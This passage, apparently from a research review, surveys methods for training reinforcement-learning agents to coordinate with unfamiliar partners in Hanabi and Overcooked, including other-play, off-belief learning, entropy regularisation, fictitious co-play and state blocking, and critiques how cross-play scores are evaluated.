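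One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-play eliminates codes like this one, but it cannot eliminate a code that treats all colours alike, because renaming the colours leaves such a code unchanged. For example, the worst partner among the other-play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

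Larger networks seemed to make such differences more likely. Separate runs of the smallest of the four designs achieved almost perfect cross-play with each other, but as the networks became more complicated, different strategies appeared and cross-play scores fell. A small network may be unable to represent many of the possible codes. The finding is tentative because each design had only three runs.

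Hu and colleagues also reported that level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchies had not worked. In level-k reasoning, a level-1 agent learns the best response to a partner who acts at random, a level-2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on. After ten levels, the agents scored 6.54 in self-play and 2.05 in cross-play. Cognitive hierarchies, in which each agent trains with all the lower levels, scored 7.22 in self-play and 2.04 in cross-play after five levels and several days of training. SAD and other-play took less than 20 hours to reach 23 points in self-play. A random partner soon loses all three lives, so the level-1 agent has little to learn from, and later levels inherit its weaknesses.

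Populations did better, with two separately trained groups of four agents scoring about 23.4 within each group and 20 across groups. But the two groups used colour hints very differently, and scored well together mainly because they seldom gave any. A partner that relied on colour hints would have exposed this difference.

### Off-belief learning step by step

Other-play needs a list of symmetries and does not remove conventions that respect them. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions.

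When a partner points out a single red card, experienced players infer that it is probably playable. An off-belief agent at the first level does not make this inference. It treats the hint as if the partner had chosen it at random, so it learns only that the card is red. If it can see no other red cards, this one has a three in ten chance of being a 1, because three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s.

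The method starts from a base policy $\pi_0$ and learns a new policy $\pi_1$. Let $\tau$ be the full course of the game, including hidden cards, and $\tau^i$ the part that player $i$ has seen. The agent's belief about the hidden cards is

$$B_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i) \propto P(\tau) \prod_t P(o_t^i \mid \tau)\, \pi_0(a_t \mid \tau_t^{-i}),$$

where $\tau_t^{-i}$ is what the partner had seen when it acted. If $\pi_0$ chooses at random, the last factor is the same for every possible hand and cancels out. Only the rules of the game and the observed facts remain.

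The agent then values each action by its consequences under this belief, assuming that everyone follows the new policy from now on:

$$Q(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}}\big[r + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big], \qquad \pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) \propto \exp\big(Q(a \mid \tau^i)/T\big).$$

Here $\tau'$ is the game after the action and $T$ is a small temperature that leaves some randomness in the choice. The agent treats the past and the future differently. It expects its partner to use facts sensibly later, so it still has a reason to give useful hints. A level-k agent lacks this reason because it expects a random partner to keep acting at random.

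In Hanabi, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A network watches games played by the base policy and learns to guess a player's own hand from what that player has seen.
2. The new agent plays a real game. At each turn it chooses an action and draws an imaginary hand from the belief network.
3. A simulator applies the action to the imaginary game and lets the partner reply there with the current version of the new policy.
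4. The imaginary rewards, plus the estimated value of the agent's next turn, become the learning target for the action. The real game then continues.

A private code cannot form under this procedure. Even if Alice begins to hint red whenever Bob should discard, Bob's imaginary hands come from games with random hints, so he never learns to connect the hint with discarding.

### Why there is only one solution

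Ordinary self-play has many solutions because the meaning of a hint depends on the partner's policy, which depends on how others will interpret the hint. In off-belief learning, the base policy $\pi_0$ fixes the beliefs before training begins. Each action at the last turn of the game therefore has a definite value, and the formula with $T$ turns these values into exactly one policy, even if some actions have equal values. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier turn, back to the start of the game. Two designers who use the same $\pi_0$ and $T$ should therefore obtain the same policy.

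The proof requires players to take turns. If both act at once in a single-round game, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. Designers can split a simultaneous move into two turns and hide the first choice from the second player, but the result may depend on who goes first. Even then, the unique solution can be poor. Muglich and colleagues describe a two-round game with three levers, where players who failed to match can both switch to the lever neither has pulled. Other-play finds this solution, while off-belief agents assume their partners act randomly and end up choosing at random too.

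Hu and colleagues first tried off-belief learning on the game with the cat, the dog and the light, which Hayler and colleagues later gave to language models. All ten self-play agents used the light, and pairs of them scored 10 or −10 depending on whether their codes agreed. The first-level off-belief agents always gave up points to remove the barrier and scored 5 with every partner.

### Scores and costs

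A policy without any conventions plays Hanabi cautiously. First-level agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. Identifying a card completely can take two hints, and hints are scarce, so the agents often ran out. Late in the game, they sometimes gambled on an unknown card if they had lives to spare. They averaged 20.92 points in self-play, about three points below the best self-play agents of the time, and 20.85 in cross-play.

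Running the procedure again with the first-level policy as $\pi_0$ recovers most of the missing points. First-level agents tend to hint at useful cards, so a second-level agent may infer that a hinted card is useful. They also hint a card's colour or its rank first, depending on which is more likely to let the partner play, and the next level learns to infer something from the order. These conventions arise from the game's rules in the same way in every run. By the fourth level, the cross-play score reached 23.76. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) cites a measure of convention use in such agents that rises at every level, from 1.57 percentage points at the first to 21.68 at the fifth.

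The method takes a lot of computation because each level needs its own belief network and policy, and the levels must be trained one after another. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) needed more than 240 hours on one graphics processor for a single six-level run of their version. Small errors also accumulate. In the cat-and-dog game, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels because some situations were too rare for the agents to learn about reliably.

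### What a high cross-play score can hide

Hu and colleagues also paired their agents with three other partners. "Rank Bot" was picked at random from the five other-play agents in the same experiment, so it is unfamiliar to agents trained with any other method. "Color Bot" is an other-play agent that received extra reward for colour hints during the first half of its training. "Clone Bot" is a human proxy trained on about 241,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena.

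| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Level-k | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

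Other-play agents scored 21.77 with each other but only 4.05 with Color Bot. When the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and the partner has just drawn the red 3, Rank Bot hints "3" to show that the card is playable, while Color Bot hints "red". Other-play's shuffling of the colours rules out neither convention. Nearly all other-play runs happen to settle on ranks, so they play well together, which counts as success in cross-play. In the 2020 experiment, one of the 12 runs settled on colours, and it was the worst partner for the others.

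Agents can therefore score well in cross-play either because they avoided arbitrary conventions or because they all learned the same one, favoured by the algorithm, the network or the way the program presents the game. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by pairing the agents with a partner that uses a different convention, but not by pairing more runs of the same method.

Cross-play scores can even rank methods in the wrong order for a particular partner. Other-play scored higher than first-level off-belief learning in cross-play, 21.77 to 20.85, but five points lower when paired with Clone Bot. The level-k agents, which did much better in this version than in the 2020 attempt, also scored higher than other-play with Clone Bot despite scoring lower in cross-play. Clone Bot scores 21.01 with a copy of itself, so its own weakness explains little of other-play's low score of 8.55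 with it.

Hu and colleagues take their results as evidence that progress in cross-play carries over to other kinds of partner. This mostly held within off-belief learning. From the second level to the fourth, however, the cross-play score rose by half a point and the score with Color Bot rose by three, while the score with Rank Bot fell by one and a half. The higher-level agents had adopted conventions that suited Color Bot better than Rank Bot.

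A low cross-play score is more informative than a high one. If agents from different training runs of the same algorithm cannot cooperate, there is little reason to expect any of them to cooperate with a stranger. Hu and colleagues treated high cross-play as necessary for playing well with people, which is reasonable, but it is not sufficient.

### Learned symmetries and more randomness

Other-play's results also depend heavily on the learning algorithm used with it. Muglich and colleagues combined it with IPPO, a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy in small steps, and used all 120 colour renamings. The cross-play score rose only from 4.02 to 8.61. With the broader symmetries described earlier, which turn good policies into other good policies, the score reached 21.64.

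Each designer in that experiment learned the symmetries separately, so nobody had to tell the agents that colours are interchangeable. The designer first trained six self-play policies and froze them. An algorithm then swapped two actions, such as two hints, and trained a network to relabel the observations so that the altered policies still scored well. The designer kept the best 11 of 64 learned relabellings and used them for other-play.

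The method was much less successful in OvercookedV2, a version of the kitchen game with hidden information. Average cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two shrank by more than 90%, almost entirely because the agents scored lower with their own training partners.

Forkel and colleagues found that plain IPPO can do better than all these methods in Hanabi after changing only the entropy coefficient $\alpha$, which sets how strongly an agent is rewarded for keeping its choices random. They illustrate the effect with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward in this table.

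| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | -2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | -2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained together through self-play settle on action 1 or action 2 and earn 2, but agents trained separately this way average 0 when paired. A large bonus for randomness during training stops either agent from committing to one of these actions. Action 3 is the best choice against a partner who is equally likely to choose 1 or 2, so both agents come to favour it slightly. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action, which is action 3, so any two agents earn 1.

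Forkel and colleagues proved that, above some finite value of $\alpha$, training from any starting point leads to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers exact, continuous learning with a separate entry for every possible history. After finding a mistake, they withdrew an earlier claim about learning in discrete, noisy steps.

In two-player Hanabi, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, close to the self-play score of 24.48. The same change increased the cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28 with three players and from 0.31 to 24.10 with four. With five players, $\alpha$ had to be 0.08, and the score rose from 0.32 to 21.27, or to 23.59 with another network design. Much of the failure that researchers had attributed to self-play itself was therefore due to setting $\alpha$ too low. One two-player run took a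 little over 40 hours.

But more randomness does not always help. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where revealing the animal lowers the reward by 8, the best safe plan is still to reveal it, for a reward of 2. When $\alpha$ is high enough to prevent private codes, though, Alice cannot rely on Bob to guess correctly even after he sees the animal, so she quits for a reward of 1. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents became compatible only when $\alpha$ was so high that they learned almost nothing.

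These scores between runs of one method also have the weakness that Color Bot exposed, because the proof guarantees that all runs reach the same policy but not that anyone else will play that way.

### When strangers need a cue: MATE

Other-play cannot help two players who must pick the same card out of five that differ only in colour and position, because it shuffles the colours and positions. In October 2026, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* introduced MATE, which lets each agent see where its partner was attending a moment ago.

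An agent's network produces a map of how much weight it gives to each part of the scene. At every step, MATE passes this map to the partner as an additional input, translated between the two players' shuffled views. It also adds a term to the training loss, the average of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ for the two agents, where

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t,\,e} q_t^j(e)\,\log p_t^i(e).$$

The sum runs over all $T$ steps of the episode and all relevant objects. Here $p_t^i(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$, and $q_t^j(e)$ is larger the sooner partner $j$ will focus on that object. The loss is low when each agent looks at what the other is about to look at. It excludes attention to empty background, so the agents cannot use an arbitrary patch of floor as a signal. The environment's reward is unchanged.

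In the card game, players have seven steps to deliberate before they choose privately. MATE agents picked the same card 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with agents from other runs. Other-play and high-entropy IPPO stayed at chance (20%) in cross-play. Removing any one of MATE's three parts (the shuffling, the partner's map or the loss) also reduced cross-play to chance. Without shuffling, the agents still scored perfectly with their training partners, so they had evidently gone back to using a private code.

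The comparison with other-play is uneven because other-play agents receive no information from their partner in this game and so could not beat chance. The version without the extra loss is a better control because it had the same channel. It still failed, so having a shared view is not enough for agents to learn to use it in compatible ways.

MATE's advantage was smaller where agents could already observe each other's behaviour. In a foraging game where two agents must collect each apple together, it scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for plain IPPO. In OvercookedV2, it scored 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 125.3 for high-entropy IPPO and 116.8 for other-play. The standard error on the high-entropy score was 14.4, so the evidence that MATE beats high-entropy IPPO is weak. MATE also needs a program that detects the relevant objects during training, and its agents rely on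 reading their partner's attention map. An agent trained with another method might have no such map, or one that means something else.

### One Hanabi agent for several team sizes

The marine experiments moved teams to larger battles but kept the teammates together. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) changed both the team size and the partners. Standard Hanabi agents have the same limitation as the ordinary marine networks, because the number of players changes the layout of their input and their list of actions. The new agent, R3D2, reads a written description of the game, so another player's hand only adds a few lines to the text.

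Actions are also short texts, such as "reveal blue 2". One part of the network turns the situation $s$ into a vector $f(s)$ and another turns each action into a vector $g(a)$. In the design that R3D2 adapts, the value of an action is the product

$$Q(s, a) = f(s)^\top g(a),$$

so the network can evaluate any number of actions, including hints to a fifth player it has never had before. R3D2 combines the vectors in a slightly more elaborate way, but keeps this flexibility.

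Sudhakar and colleagues tested transfer by forming $n$-player teams from agents trained in separate runs, some with $n$ players and the rest with a different number. These mixed teams generally cooperated well. An agent trained on all four team sizes at once, with the same training budget as a single-size specialist, was competitive at each size and worked well with the specialists.

R3D2 trains by ordinary self-play, without shuffled colours or special beliefs, yet in two-player games its cross-play score was about as high as its self-play score. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text makes symmetries easier to learn, because two situations that differ only in colour have nearly identical descriptions. Text alone was not enough, since an agent that read the same descriptions but chose from a fixed list of actions scored higher in cross-play than the standard agent but well below R3D2.

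The experiments also paired R3D2 with agents trained by other methods, which same-method cross-play does not test. R3D2 worked better with off-belief agents than either plain self-play or other-play agents did. With plain self-play agents, the least flexible partners, it scored higher than off-belief agents did. The version trained on all team sizes seemed to do better still with agents from unfamiliar methods, perhaps because it had encountered more varied play. But each method had only three runs, and all of them, including R3D2, build on the same learning algorithm, R2D2, so the partners may have been more alike than they appear.

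## Experiments that vary training partners and training environments

R3D2's designers suspected that varied experience had made it a better partner. Other researchers have tested this idea more directly, mostly in Overcooked. Most studies vary the ego agent's training partners, a few vary the kitchens it trains in, and one recent method varies both.

### Fictitious co-play

The simplest way to get a varied partner population is to run self-play many times. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced a method of this kind called fictitious co-play. The researchers first train 32 self-play agents in one kitchen, changing only the random seed. They save three copies of each agent: one before any training, one when it reaches half its final reward, and one at the end. These 96 copies then stop learning, and the ego agent trains with partners drawn from them at random. Its goal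 is the best response to the whole population,

$$\pi_e \in \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{96}\sum_{k=1}^{96} J(\pi, \pi_k).$$

The different seeds produce partners with different conventions, such as which way to walk around a counter. The early copies provide unskilled partners without extra training, because the self-play agents pass through those stages anyway. Freezing the partners forces the ego agent to adapt to them, since a frozen partner that always passes on the left will keep doing so. In population play, an older method, all the agents learn together and tend to end up playing alike.

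The table shows the average number of soups delivered per 540-step round, across five kitchens. In the last two columns, the ego agent trained only with the final copies.

| Held-out partner | All three copies | Final copies only | Final copies, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier copies more than halved the score with the human proxy. It also cut the population from 96 policies to 32, which might explain part of the drop. But the populations in the last two columns both have 32 partners, and the one with several network designs did better, so variety helps even when the number of partners stays the same. Varying the network design added nothing when the earlier copies were present.

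The human proxy is the most informative test partner because the other two kinds were produced in much the same way as the training population. When paired with the proxy, fictitious co-play even outperformed an agent trained with a separate model of human play. The researchers warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large population to represent enough strategies.

### Partners that train to be incompatible

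Two random seeds can easily lead to the same convention, and then the second partner teaches the ego agent little. Several methods therefore reward partners for being different. BRDiv and CoMeDi, both included in the *JaxAHT* library, do this through adversarial objectives. In simplified form, if $b_i$ is the partner that learned to play with policy $\pi_i$, such an objective is

$$\sum_i J(\pi_i, b_i) - \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i, b_j), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

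The first sum rewards each policy for playing well with its own partner, and the second penalises it for playing well with other policies' partners. If a population has learned to circle the kitchen clockwise, a new policy can score well by circling anticlockwise.

ROTATE also takes the current ego agent into account. It alternates between creating a partner that the ego agent handles badly and training the ego agent with all the partners created so far. Each new partner $\pi_p$ has to produce a large cooperative regret,

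$$J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_p), \pi_p) - J(\pi_e, \pi_p),$$

which is the return a best response would earn minus what the ego agent earns. A partner that earns 200 with its best response and 40 with the ego agent has a regret of 160. A useless partner that earns 5 with everybody has a regret of 0, so ROTATE has no reason to create it.

A policy can satisfy these objectives without cooking any differently from other policies. It can begin each round with a secret signal, such as turning left twice, then cook normally if its partner gives the right reply and block the dish rack if not. It then earns a high reward with its own partner and almost nothing with others. An ego agent that trains with this saboteur learns the signal, which is useless with real strangers. Regret alone does not solve the problem, because the best response to a saboteur has also learned the signal.

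*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes CoMeDi as minimising cross-play reward and using mixed play to prevent self-sabotage. In mixed play, some training rounds start from a situation reached by mixing moves from self-play and cross-play. The policy then plays with its usual partner and is trained to maximise their reward. The greeting may already have gone wrong by then, so a policy that responds by blocking the dish rack loses reward. The policy can still prefer an unusual route if that doesn't reduce its reward with its own partner.

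Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, measured how differently the members of a population act in the same situations. On their scale, where 0 means that all members act alike, CoMeDi's population averaged 0.429 across the five classic kitchens, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play and 0.336 for maximum entropy population-based training, which rewards a population for varied actions overall. A population that is varied on average can still contain near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, two of the eight maximum entropy agents differed by only 0.005. More varied actions also do not guarantee a better ego agent, and in *JaxAHT*'s tuned comparison fictitious co-play was surprisingly competitive with the adversarial methods.

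### E3T: noise instead of a population

Training dozens of partners before the ego agent can start is expensive. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, avoid this cost by making the partner a noisy copy of the ego agent. In their method, E3T, the partner's policy is

$$\pi_p = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_e + \epsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}},$$

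so it acts at random a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. A second network predicts the partner's next action from what has happened so far, and the ego agent uses this prediction to choose its own action. Yan and colleagues report scores comparable to or better than those of population methods, with much more efficient training.

Noise produces many odd moves but few consistent alternative plans. Suppose the ego agent always walks clockwise. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and six possible actions, its noisy copy takes any particular other action with probability 1/12, so it will take five given steps in the opposite direction about once in 250,000 attempts. The ego agent therefore gets a lot of practice recovering from a partner's mistakes, but almost none working with a competent partner who prefers to walk the other way.

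### A toy game with moving goals

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried to train an agent to cooperate with new partners without exposing it to any other partners during training. Their method, cross-environment cooperation, trains one agent by ordinary self-play in a different environment each time.

The first experiment used a small grid with two green squares. The agents lose 1 point on each step and earn 3 on every step that they occupy different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents. In one training run, the agents may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while in another they learn the reverse.

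An ideal partner would need three steps to see what the other agent is doing and reach the right square, then earn a net 2 for each of the remaining 97 steps. As a fraction of the 200 points that 100 perfect steps would bring, this oracle scores

$$\frac{-3 + 2 \times 97}{200} = 0.955.$$

Cross-environment agents were trained with random starting points and goals, but never on the fixed version. When paired with agents from other runs, they scored 0.931 on the fixed version and 0.966 on 100 other new arrangements. Self-play agents trained on the fixed version coordinated badly even on that version. Fictitious co-play did better on the fixed version but failed when the arrangement changed.

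Random arrangements may help because one way of dividing the goals usually gives shorter routes, which favors the same division in every training run. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the routes are equally short in the fixed version, so the agents must also have learned to respond to their partner's movements. They also needed memory, since a version without it never achieved a positive reward in training.

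The method did less well when Jha and colleagues added two pink squares, so that the agents could occupy either both green squares or both pink ones. This raised the number of equally good plans from two to four. On the fixed arrangement, the cross-environment score fell to 0.404, still ahead of fictitious co-play's 0.251. On new arrangements, cross-environment training scored 0.446 and fictitious co-play scored 0.005. Varied environments still helped most, but they left much of the coordination problem unsolved.

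### Billions of steps in generated kitchens

Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ Overcooked kitchens. It starts with one of the five classic kitchens and removes everything except the walls. It then places a pot, an onion pile, a plate pile and a serving counter where a cook can reach them, adds more objects at random, and rotates some kitchens by 90 degrees. It discards any kitchen whose objects are in the same places as those in a test kitchen.

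The researchers trained agents with every method for 3 billion steps, using six random seeds. For self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, they trained a separate agent for each classic kitchen. They trained the cross-environment agents only in generated kitchens and tested them in the five classic kitchens and in 100 others that no agent had seen.

In the classic kitchens, cross-environment agents had a higher average cross-play score than agents trained by any of the single-kitchen methods, although only the single-kitchen agents had practised there. Fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero in all 100 new kitchens. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned sequences of actions, such as moving to the third cell from the left and interacting, which stop working when the objects move.

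The researchers also gave trained cross-environment agents another 100 million steps of self-play in a single classic kitchen. This fine-tuning substantially raised the cross-play score in that kitchen but lowered it in the 100 new kitchens. Fine-tuning may therefore be worthwhile, but only if the designer knows which kitchen the agent will work in.

Jha and colleagues also paired agents from different methods, to check whether all the runs had just learned the same habit, as most other-play runs did in Hanabi. They then modelled a population of designers who gradually switch to whichever method scores higher with the current mix of partners. In both sets of kitchens, the designers moved towards cross-environment training or its fine-tuned version. In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent had learned to circle clockwise and another anticlockwise. The two struggled together, but a cross-environment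 agent could work with both.

The test kitchens resembled the training kitchens. The generator used the walls of the five classic kitchens, so even the "held-out" classics were new arrangements of objects within familiar walls, and the 100 new kitchens came from the same generator. The results show that an agent can cope with rearranged objects and unfamiliar partners at the same time. A completely different floor plan would be a harder test.

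Scores were also still rising in all five classic kitchens after 3 billion training steps, most slowly in those with many possible strategies, such as Counter Circuit. The final scores therefore underestimate what the method could achieve with more training.

### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge and impossible kitchens

An earlier project, *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024), had less success with varied kitchens. It is a benchmark for cooperation with unknown partners in unfamiliar kitchens, and it uses unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm chooses or generates training environments as the agent learns. According to Jha and colleagues, the resulting agents generalise poorly to new partners in held-out kitchens.

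They point out that this benchmark did not prevent impossible kitchens, such as one where no cook can reach the only pot. The agents earn no reward there whatever they do, so they learn nothing about cooperation. If a quarter of the training kitchens were impossible, a quarter of the training steps would be wasted. That would slow learning, but it would not explain why agents have particular trouble with new partners.

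The damage could be greater if the algorithm tends to select impossible kitchens. Many environment design methods select environments with high regret, which here means the gap between the best possible reward in an environment and the reward the agent earns. An impossible kitchen has zero regret, because no agent can earn any reward in it. But the algorithm has to estimate regret, and may wrongly assign an impossible kitchen the high regret of a very difficult one.

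The explanation is plausible but untested, since Jha and colleagues did not train their agent without the solvability check. The two projects also chose their training kitchens differently, and *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) suggests that this matters too. Researchers generated 6,000 kitchens for that study and used a path-finding algorithm to check that cooks could reach the objects. Even with these checks, choosing kitchens by the agents' return produced better ego agents than choosing them by regret. Removing impossible kitchens might therefore not have been enough to fix the earlier benchmark. Testing this would require training agents with and without the check while keeping the selection rule, network and training time the same.

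### State blocking: new partner habits in the same kitchen

Generating kitchens requires access to the simulator's layout. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, instead change what the training partner tries to avoid. They pick a state $\tilde{s}$ of the game and subtract a penalty from the partner's reward whenever the game comes close to it:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon},$$

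where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A partner that gets a penalty near the lower corridor, for example, learns to use the upper one. It still wants to deliver soup, so its behaviour is unusual but purposeful, unlike the random moves in E3T.

Two policies train at the same time. The first has information about which state carries the penalty and learns to work around that state. The second, the ego agent, trains with the ordinary reward and has no information about the penalty. The ego agent's partner is a copy of itself in half of its training rounds and the first policy in the other half. The layout, the rules and the ego agent's reward never change.

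Blocking the only plate pile would just produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates how much each block lowers the expected return from the start of the game, a quantity written $\Delta V(\tilde{s})$, and chooses states with probability

$$P(\tilde{s}) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\, \Delta V(\tilde{s})\big).$$

The parameter $\beta$ starts at 0, which makes all states equally likely, and rises to 1 during training. Harmful blocks become rarer as $\beta$ rises.

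Kang and colleagues first tested state blocking with four agents that start in the centre of a grid and have to reach four different goals, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 in cross-play. Fictitious co-play scored 236 in cross-play, and state blocking scored 957. The fictitious co-play population came from ten self-play runs, so if each run settled on one assignment, the population covered at most ten of the 24.

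The next table gives average cross-play scores in the classic kitchens.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | E3T | Cross-environment | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 38 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 98 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 165 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 105 | 81 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 226 | 251 | 493 |

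State blocking scored highest in four kitchens and nearly matched self-play in the fifth, where the cooks hardly need to coordinate. In Counter Circuit, its score fell from 168 to 38 when the ego agent trained without the partners that avoid blocked states, and to 69 when it trained without copies of itself, so it evidently needs practice with both. Choosing the blocked states uniformly reduced the score to 119.

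Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking's penalty and maximum number of blocked states for each kitchen, using cross-play results from that kitchen. Its lead over methods without this tuning may therefore be inflated. State blocking also had the highest average score with partners from other methods, so its runs are unlikely to have merely learned a common habit. Cross-environment agents were left out of that test because their observation format was incompatible.

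The table also contradicts the ranking that Jha and colleagues found. Fictitious co-play beats cross-environment training in four of the five kitchens, although it had only 30 million training steps per kitchen and the cross-environment agent had 3 billion in total. The two studies used different networks and different amounts of training for fictitious co-play, and either difference could have contributed to the reversal. It is unclear which method is better in the classic kitchens.

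### Comparisons at equal training steps

Jha and colleagues gave every method 3 billion training steps to compare the effect of adding kitchens with that of adding partners. Their results support training in many kitchens if a designer has that many steps and expects the objects to move, because agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero when the objects moved.

The same comparison is much weaker evidence on whether partner variety or environment variety better prepares agents for unfamiliar partners, because both factors change at once. Fictitious co-play uses many partners in one kitchen, while cross-environment cooperation uses one partner in many kitchens. The zero scores in the new kitchens show only that agents need to train in more than one kitchen, and the scores would probably have been zero even with a thousand training partners.

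Agents trained for the same number of steps can also be at different stages of learning. The cross-environment agents were still improving at 3 billion steps, whereas an agent trained for 3 billion steps in one kitchen may have stopped learning long before. Total training time also depends on how many kitchens the designer needs. On Kang and colleagues' hardware, cross-environment training took 44 hours once, while fictitious co-play took about 3 hours and 12 minutes per kitchen. Fictitious co-play therefore took less time for up to 13 kitchens and more for 14 or more.

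To separate the two factors, an experiment needs all four combinations:

| | One environment | Many environments |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies of itself as partners** | Self-play | Cross-environment cooperation |
| **A partner population** | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment co-play |

Jha and colleagues tried varying both partners and environments by combining cross-environment training with E3T's noisy partner. In the classic kitchens, the cross-play score fell from about 131 to 28. In the 100 new kitchens, the combination scored 58, more than the fine-tuned agents' 42. Its training reward was about half that of plain cross-environment training after the same number of steps. The researchers suspect that noisy partners in changing kitchens require larger networks and more training, so the low score does not show that the two kinds of variety are incompatible.

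Zhang and colleagues filled the cell more successfully with cross-environment co-play. They trained six self-play agents on generated kitchens, saved an early, a middle and a late copy of each, and then trained an ego agent with these frozen partners, again on generated kitchens. The ego agent also learned to predict the next state of the game. Its memory network summarises the round so far as a vector $z_t$, and training adds the loss

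$$-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t^e),$$

where $a_t^e$ is the ego agent's own action. The next state also depends on what the partner does, so a good prediction requires $z_t$ to contain information about the partner.

One experiment compared all four combinations of training partners and environments in a grid game where both agents have to reach the same goal out of two. All four did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Cross-environment agents handled new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both the partners and the goal positions were new, they earned about half as much as cross-environment co-play agents.

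This differs from the green-squares game, where environment variety was almost enough by itself, perhaps because those agents had to split up. If each agent goes to its nearest square, they will often end up on different squares. Agents that have to meet cannot rely on this rule, because the goal nearest to one may be farthest from the other. They need another rule, and separate training runs can settle on different ones.

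Agents trained across environments also kept different conventions in Overcooked. When Zhang and colleagues put these agents in the same position in Coordination Ring, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. Training an ego agent with this mixed population improved cross-play over plain cross-environment training, both in the classic kitchens and in 100 new ones. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the score.

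The ego agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot needed one more onion and the right pot, which was closer to the ego agent, needed two. The ego agent tended to put its onion in the right pot and leave a well-trained partner to add the last one, but when the partner was poorly trained, it more often walked to the upper pot and completed that soup itself.

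The improvement required more training in total. The six partners and the ego agent each trained for 3 billion steps, or 21 billion in all, compared with 3 billion for a single cross-environment agent. Jha and colleagues found that scores were still rising at 3 billion steps, so some of the difference might disappear if the single agent trained for longer. A fair test would include the partners' training when matching the total number of steps, and would continue until the scores level off.

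Even that test would not completely separate the two kinds of variety. An agent that plays with a copy of itself in a new kitchen also sees its partner behave in new ways, and an unfamiliar partner can lead it into parts of a familiar kitchen it has never visited. Both kinds of variety increase state coverage. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) increased it directly by adding to the training states that unknown partners might cause.

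## Experiments that re-examine the benchmarks and earlier results

Two agents from separate training runs can score poorly together for several reasons. One may be bad at the game. Both may be competent but not know what to do in situations they never met in training. Or they may follow conflicting conventions, such as walking round a counter in opposite directions. Gessler and colleagues count only conflicting conventions as a true coordination problem, and they asked how much of the failure in Overcooked these conventions cause.

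They had tried the trained agents that Carroll and colleagues put online. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents stopped making progress when a person did something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting an onion down and picking it up again. The agents could still have made more soup by the usual steps, and no convention prevented them from doing so.

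### The button game

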